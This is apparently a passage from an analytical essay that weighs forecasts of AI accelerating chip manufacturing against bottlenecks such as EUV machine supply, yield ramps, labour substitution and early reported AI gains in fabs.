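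The delay of "many months" is more doubtful. A fab can often start making a new NVIDIA design right away, but if ASML's researchers improve the EUV machine, ASML still has to build the new machines and chipmakers have to install them. Materials research can take far longer, as it did with hafnium. Forethought acknowledges these differences but argues that AI would speed up the quick parts first, and that this progress would then shorten the slow ones. That may be true eventually, but it gives little reason to expect faster lithography in the first few years.

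The argument for the chip production loop is simpler. Twice as many robots, with twice as many factories and machines, can make twice as much, including more robots. If the robots also improve their own design, output more than doubles. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, cites a model by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 raise economic growth to 30% a year. The economy would then double about every two and a half years.

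The loop works only if robots can do every essential job. If they could double everything in a fab except its EUV machines, those machines would still limit its output. Forethought's version of the loop therefore includes the whole supply chain, from mining to the finished factory.

Neither Forethought nor 80,000 Hours expects an immediate jump in chip production. In Forethought's gradual scenario, AI progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up later. 80,000 Hours writes that the feedback loops outside software may take five to 20 years.

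### A fab engineer's estimate

An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States expects a much smaller effect. In *Why AGI May not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the engineer imagines AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. The industry association SEMI expects leading-edge capacity (7 nm and below) to grow 14% a year. The engineer thinks such AI would raise that growth to only about 17–18% a year over the next two to three years, even with capable humanoid robots. By that estimate, chipmakers would have 8–11% more capacity after three years than they would without the AI.

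The engineer's main reason is the supply of machines. Customers wait 12–18 months for an EUV machine, and assembling and installing one takes seven to nine months. Even if AI did all of ASML's planning, ASML's suppliers would still have to make and test the parts.

The engineer also doubts that AI can replace trial wafers. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and sensors may miss the signal that would explain it. Some faults appear only when a fab runs 1,000 wafers a day. Reaching a good yield on a leading-edge process has usually taken one to two years. AI can analyse each trial faster, but the wafers still spend months in the fab.

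Other physical processes take time too. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and engineers run new equipment for weeks or months to expose faults that develop slowly.

The engineer thinks robots would add little because machines already do nearly everything in a leading-edge fab except maintenance and repair. A robot that mistook one seal for a similar one could cause enormous losses, so chipmakers would test it for months before trusting it. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than 1%. Fabs are short of technicians, but people can learn the job in eight weeks to two years.

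The growth figure is much weaker than the reasons behind it. The engineer calls it a guess and says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped heavily with the post's research and writing. LessWrong's copy has a notice that the site does not accept heavily AI-assisted work. The post also gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year, the correct figure, in another.

Planned expansion also makes 17–18% look low. ASML's planned deliveries would increase the number of EUV machines in use by about a quarter a year from 2026 to 2028. TSMC's 3 nm capacity was due to grow by over 40% in 2026, partly because the company was converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm. These figures aren't fully comparable with SEMI's, since EUV machines also make memory and newer chips need more EUV steps. But they suggest that strong demand alone can produce faster growth than the engineer expects from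 AGI.

The estimate also covers less than Forethought's argument. It counts only wafers, so it leaves out gains from making better chips on the same number of wafers. It covers only two to three years, and a new factory for EUV parts might take that long to open. Chip production could therefore grow only slightly faster at first, as the engineer expects, and accelerate later, as Forethought expects.

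### Why labour's share of costs settles little

Some sceptics argue that labour makes up only 20–30% of a fab's costs, too little for AI workers to make much difference. Published figures for this share vary widely:

- TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) puts labour at less than 2% of the cost of a TSMC wafer, and equipment at well over two-thirds.
- McKinsey's *Reducing indirect labor costs at semiconductor companies* puts indirect labour, such as engineers and managers, at 18–20% of a fab's yearly manufacturing expenses.
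- FRED's *Labor Share for Manufacturing*, an official American series, gives 32.9% for 2023, but it covers all semiconductors and many other electronic components.

TechInsights' figure is probably the most accurate for an advanced fab, because it comes from a detailed model of individual machines and process steps. But it counts the labor of making those machines as an equipment cost, so AI that helped ASML or Zeiss could matter even if it replaced nobody in the fab.

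Others reply that a cost share alone does not show how output would respond if labour became abundant. Economists often describe production with a Cobb-Douglas formula. With a labour share of 0.25, it is:

output = labour^0.25 × machines^0.75

Under this formula, labour in a competitive market receives 25% of the income whether workers are scarce or plentiful, so you can't detect a labour shortage from that share. Ten times as much labour with the same machines produces about 1.8 times the output (10^0.25).

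The gain grows if some of the extra output goes into new machines. Suppose 10% of machines wear out each year, and a fixed share of output goes into new ones, which at first is just enough to replace those that wear out. Output then rises to 1.8 times its old level immediately, 2.9 times after ten years, 4.0 times after 20, and eventually ten times. In this example, labour that makes up a small share of costs can therefore have a large effect, but only over decades.

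Cobb-Douglas also assumes that labour can replace machines fairly easily. A more general formula includes the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low when one is a poor substitute for the other:

output = [0.25 × labour^ρ + 0.75 × machines^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula. The table shows output as a multiple of its original level when the number of machines stays the same. The last column replaces the 25% labour share with TechInsights' upper limit of 2%.

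| σ | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour | Ten times the labour, 2% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.78 | No limit | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.02 |
| 0.2 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.01 |

In an existing fab, σ is probably low. A thousand more engineers cannot get many more wafers through an EUV machine that already runs 90% of the time, although they might improve its speed or the yield. Over a longer period σ should be higher, because engineers can redesign the process to need fewer passes. The sceptics' conclusion is therefore reasonable for the next few years, but because labour replaces machines poorly, not because of the 20–30% share.

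### What AI has changed in fabs so far

Some of the clearest reported results come from Intel, which used AI agents for eight months to look after the systems that supply its fabs with pure water, cooling, gases and chemicals. The agents look for the cause of a fault and draft a work order, which an engineer must approve. According to *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감* (이, 2026), Intel now finds problems 30% faster, technicians have 15–20% less work, and one case alone saves about $7.5 million a year.

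Intel also saves more than 120,000 working hours a year, equal to the work of about 67 full-time employees. That is useful but small for a company with many fabs. These systems do not process wafers, but a fault in one can contaminate wafers or stop a production line. The results include no figure for how many additional chips were produced, if any.

The consulting firm McKinsey reports gains of similar size. Its *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* describes a North American fab project where AI scheduling cut construction time by two months, or 10%, and cost by 12%. McKinsey also estimates that AI can shorten machine downtime by 30%, or about 15 hours per failure, and raise equipment output by 3–5%. The firm sells advice on such projects, so these may be among the better cases.

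Even so, small percentage gains can matter when machines are scarce. Chipmakers should have about 340 EUV machines by the end of 2026. If AI got 3–5% more output from them, that would be like adding 10–17 machines, or about two to three months of ASML's planned 2026 deliveries. Opening a fab that makes 30,000 wafers a month two months early would add 60,000 wafers, enough for the 3 nm dies in about one gigawatt of Rubin chips. The fab would gain those wafers only once, though, while higher machine output would help every year.

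Equipment makers are also using AI to reduce the number of trial wafers. Lam Research, which makes machines for etching and depositing materials, builds a "digital twin", a computer model of a manufacturing process. Semiconductor Engineering's *Accelerating GAA Logic Yield Optimization With Digital Twins* describes how Lam's engineers used machine learning to reduce several kinds of failure at once, raising the yield from 1.6% to 87.2%. The improvement was in virtual data, so a real fab's yield might not rise as much.

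Lam promises more modest savings in practice. Silicon Semiconductor's *Fabtex Yield Optimizer improves processes for high volume Manufacturing* describes a demonstration in which Lam's software saved "multiple weeks" in reaching a target yield. Saving six weeks would shorten an 18-month ramp by 8%. In October 2026, Lam Research's *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield* presented a version for memory that reduces wafer experimentation but doesn't eliminate it.

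Calculations are easier to speed up than physical work. *엔비디아·지멘스, 차세대 AI 칩 노광 연산 최대 12배 가속* (이, 2026) reported in October that NVIDIA and Siemens had accelerated computational lithography by up to 12 times. These calculations determine how to alter the pattern on a mask so that light prints the intended shape on the wafer. Faster calculations can get masks ready sooner, but they do not make lithography machines expose more wafers an hour.

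Samsung is preparing to automate much of the remaining manual work. It has built a system to share production data with its equipment and parts suppliers, as a step towards a fab without people, according to TechNews's *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026). The headline describes the plan as protection against strikes, so higher output may not be its only purpose.

Wang (2026) reported in September, in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, that Samsung's robots would probably start with preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers. ETNews confirmed in November that the new robotics team was working in the chip division. Kim (2026) reports in *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027* that Samsung also plans to show a humanoid robot for precision manufacturing at the CES trade show in January 2027 and aims to have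 AI-run factories by 2030. Samsung has not yet reported how much any of this raises output.

So far, most gains in real fabs have been between 3% and 30% on particular tasks, which fits the engineer's forecast better than a rapid acceleration. But these gains come from AI that assists people, while Forethought's argument is about AI that does all the research and later all the physical work, so the 2026 results do not refute it.

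### Which delays AI can shorten

AI can already help with analysis and planning at every stage of the supply chain. Physical work needs robots or more people, and some steps take time no matter who does them.

| Stage | What AI can change now | What needs robots or people | What takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New materials | Choosing candidates and predicting problems | Preparing and testing samples | Reliability tests |
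| Chip design | Writing and checking code | Very little before tape-out | Making masks and the first wafers |
| Raw material supply | Planning stocks and finding suppliers | Mining, refining and building plants | Qualifying new sources |
| Fab construction | Scheduling and purchasing | Building and fitting out the cleanroom | Hardening concrete and testing equipment |
| EUV machines | Design, planning and software upgrades | Making parts, assembly and installation | Coating mirrors and testing machines |
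| Yield | Finding the causes of defects and choosing trials | Repairing and adjusting machines | Processing trial wafers |
| Memory and packaging | Detecting faults and adjusting settings | Maintaining machines | Processing wafers and testing stacks |

Some of the waiting times in the last column could be shortened. Engineers could find a faster test or a construction method that needs less concrete. AI might help them find one, but they would then have to show that the new method was safe and reliable.

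AI can also save time by helping engineers choose better experiments, which could help much more than speeding up analysis. If analysis takes two weeks of a three-month yield trial, doing it instantly shortens the trial by only about 15%. Engineers who remove a fifth of the remaining defects in each three-month trial need about 18 months to cut defects by three-quarters. If AI helps them remove two-fifths each time, they need only nine months, even if every wafer takes as long to make as before.

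Approving a change to the manufacturing process can take nine to 12 months because engineers have to design experiments and test several batches of wafers. McKinsey estimates that AI could shorten this by up to 20%, or about two months, partly by using results from similar past changes.

While memory is the bottleneck, faster chip design would let companies launch new chips sooner, but they couldn't make more chips unless each one used less memory. The new designs might still do more work with the same components, which is how the chip technology loop can raise computing power without new fabs.

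### Observations that would change the forecast

Several measurable results would support one side or the other over the next few years.

| What to watch | Evidence that AI can speed up chipmaking a lot | Evidence that it can't |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Yearly output doubles within two years because parts take less time to make | Output grows slowly despite unfilled orders and wide use of AI |
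| Yield prediction | Models correctly predict the yield of a new process without trial wafers | Every new process still needs as many trials |
| Yield ramp | New processes reach good yield within months | They still take one to two years |
| Fab construction | New fabs regularly open within a year | They still take two to three years |
| Robots | They maintain machines without supervision and reduce downtime | They cause more faults or need constant supervision |

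Machine output is the easiest measure to track, but it could mislead. To double its 2026 output in two years, ASML would have to make 130 machines in 2028, 20 more than the number it was studying in July. The engineer's threshold is higher, at more than 200 a year within two years. Reaching 130 would show that machine supply is more flexible than the engineer believes, but large orders and better use of existing cleanrooms might explain the increase. If AI were responsible, suppliers should also need fewer hours to make each mirror or assemble each machine.

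In a fair test of yield prediction, chipmakers would have to record the forecast before making any wafers. Otherwise, they could adjust the model until it matched results they already had. The process would also have to be new, since predicting a small change to a familiar one is much easier. The engineer thinks passing such a test would take an almost perfect simulation of nanometre-scale physics. A less accurate model could still save many months by showing which trials to skip.

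The engineer would also reconsider if AI found a way to print fine patterns without EUV, using machines that companies could quickly make in large numbers. A chipmaker using the new method to make thousands of wafers a week at a good yield would be stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration. A demonstration alone would not be enough, because EUV took decades to get from that stage to volume production.
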